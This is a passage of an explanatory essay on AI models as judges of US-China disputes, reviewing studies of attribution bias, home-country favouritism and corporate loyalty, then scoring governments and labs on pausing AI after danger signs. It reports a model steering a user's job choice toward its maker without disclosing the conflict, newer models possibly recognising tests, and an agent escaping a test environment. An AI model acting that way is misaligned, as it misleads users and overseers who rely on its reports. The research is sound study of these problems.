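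### AI models as judges

Experiments suggest that some AI models are reasonably even-handed until they are told whose work they are judging, so they may not be ideal third-party judges. They do have two advantages: they can read the evidence in both languages, and they have no citizenship.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, China's DeepSeek Reasoner and France's Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions that varied the supposed author. When the statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pair of models. When the supposed author was "a person from China", all four agreed less. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by about 6 percent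 overall and 24 percent on international relations, where Grok's fell by 14 percent and o3-mini's by 3.

Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but one example suggests a more complicated explanation. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. It wrote in its reasoning that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position on Taiwan. It marked the statement down for not matching what it expected Chinese people to believe, which would still make it a bad judge of a Chinese dissident's argument.

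The high agreement without labels doesn't prove impartiality either. The models had written the statements themselves, and models that learn from similar text may make similar mistakes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models from three American companies with survey data on values in ten countries. All three leaned towards individualism, Claude and GPT-5.4 to almost exactly the same degree. Asking both of them would add little, for the same reason that asking a second Australian added little.

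Evidence that models favour their home countries is mixed. In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate countries and six leaders from 1 to 5 (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025). DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Yet it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and Taiwan and Japan above China. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Because there is no correct rating for a leader, the study can show that the models differ but not which of them is biased.

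Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the source of such differences by comparing seven small open models before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a company turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models had to choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only model that ended up clearly pro-Chinese. Although six of the seven models shifted in the direction that matched their origin, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

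A larger study found no favouritism towards the maker's country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the people involved. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, although they favoured Americans who could gain power without anyone losing it. The differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in refusal rates between the American and Chinese sides. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so both may be right. Together they suggest that a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict whom it will favour.

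Models can also be inconsistent without favouring their makers' countries. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described invented violations of international law and swapped the aggressor and the victim. On a 15-point scale of unevenness, all seven models scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested ones. A model that describes the same attack differently depending on the attacker is a poor choice for comparing the US and Chinese governments.

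Loyalty to the company that made them seems to be a problem for some models. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 damaging news stories. They measured how much more kindly each company's models treated stories about that company, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete partiality). The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, with no clear effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At the four companies with an effect, the newest models were the least partial, which may mean that they had become less biased or that they were better at recognising a test.

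This loyalty is often hard for users to notice. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user choosing between an interesting job and a duller one asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper that helps defend taking the duller job in 50 percent of its answers when Anthropic offered that job, and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It rarely mentioned a conflict of interest. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. However, Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which probably makes it look worse than the others.

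Hiding the source of an answer helps reduce bias. Finke and Casper found no partiality when models graded answers without being told which company's model had written each one. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends asking a model the same question with and without the source, and checking the result with a second model. Telling a model to be fair is less reliable. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers under different models' names, this instruction removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

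Hiding a country's name doesn't help when the facts reveal it, as they would in any description of a decision by the Politburo or the Supreme Court. In such cases, people could ask models from several companies and countries, in both languages, and examine the questions on which they differ. Even a fair verdict might not persuade anyone. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which warnings that a model was politically biased made it less convincing.

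### A worked test: would this actor slow down?

Governments and laboratories can both claim that they would slow down if their AI looked dangerous. The claim is vague enough for anyone to believe it about their own side. Testing it requires definitions that someone loyal to the other side could apply.

A *danger sign* could be any result the actor knows of that suggests its AI might help cause a disaster or escape control, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. *Slowing down* could mean that the actor delays a release or pauses training, despite some disadvantage to itself, without waiting for rivals to do the same. For a government, it would mean making a company in its own country do so. The table covers conduct since the start of 2025, using these definitions.

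| Observable act | US government | Chinese government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a binding rule on which danger signs require a stop, whatever rivals do | No | No | No, it weakened its earlier pledge | No, it weakened its earlier pledge |
| Delayed or withdrew a release | Yes, it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 | Partly, it reviews chatbots before public launch, mainly for content | Yes, it held back its Mythos model from general release | Partly, it delayed an open model in 2025 for more safety tests |
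| Paused training | No known case | No known case | Partly, it reports a delay from November to January | Yes, after an agent escaped from a test environment |
| Lets outsiders check what happened and why | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

With 2 points for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no, Anthropic and OpenAI each get 4, the US government gets 3, and China gets between 1 and 3. China's score is a range because its government reveals so little that it could have paused a project without outsiders knowing. An American pause could also be secret, but journalists or company staff would be more likely to reveal it. The evidence offered earlier for China's caution, such as its refusal of American chips, earns no points because it wasn't a response to a danger sign. DeepSeek would be hard to score because it has published no safety framework and did not answer the institute's survey.

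The American lead over China is fragile. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 under an export-control directive that cited national security. If officials mainly wanted to keep the model away from foreigners, the order is weaker evidence of whether they would stop an AI that endangered everyone. Counting it as "partly" would reduce the American score to 2, in the middle of China's range. Each government has shown that it can hold back its companies' products for its own reasons, but neither is known to have stopped a company from training a model because people might lose control of it.

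The laboratories' conduct looks better than their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for the option of a wider pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stop together. The pauses in the table, which both companies describe as costly, came after the institute finished collecting evidence. These pauses deserve some credit, though outsiders know about them mainly from the companies.

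Anyone who writes such a list now already knows much of what these four actors have done, and could adjust the definitions until her favourite wins. A fairer test would fix the definitions today and score only what happens next, with judges from neither country. They should also say beforehand what would change the verdict:

- **The US government** would gain points by making a company pause training while a Chinese rival was close behind. It would lose points if officials learned of a danger sign and urged the company to continue.
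- **The Chinese government** would gain points by publishing a checkable account of a project it had stopped. It would lose points if documents showed that officials had hidden a danger sign.
- **Anthropic and OpenAI** would gain points by restoring a promise to pause whatever their rivals do, and then keeping it. They would lose points if leaders overruled their own safety staff, which OpenAI's framework allows.

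Each new case should change people's confidence that an actor is cautious by a limited amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious actor pauses after 70 percent of danger signs and a reckless one after 20 percent, perhaps for publicity. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that an actor is cautious should be 78 percent confident after one pause and 92 percent confident after two. If the actor pauses once and then ignores the next danger sign, her confidence should fall back to 57 percent. These figures assume that the cases are comparable. A company that pauses for six weeks while well ahead might refuse to pause when that would let a rival take the lead, and no one is known to have lost the lead because of any act in the table.

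A few more years of such cases could show which actors keep their promises while rivals, customers or superiors can still punish them. But whether the long-run future would be better under one actor's leadership also depends on what that actor, or its successors, would do once nobody could punish them. Waiting longer would not settle which actor would be better, because at most one of the rivals is likely to get that much power.
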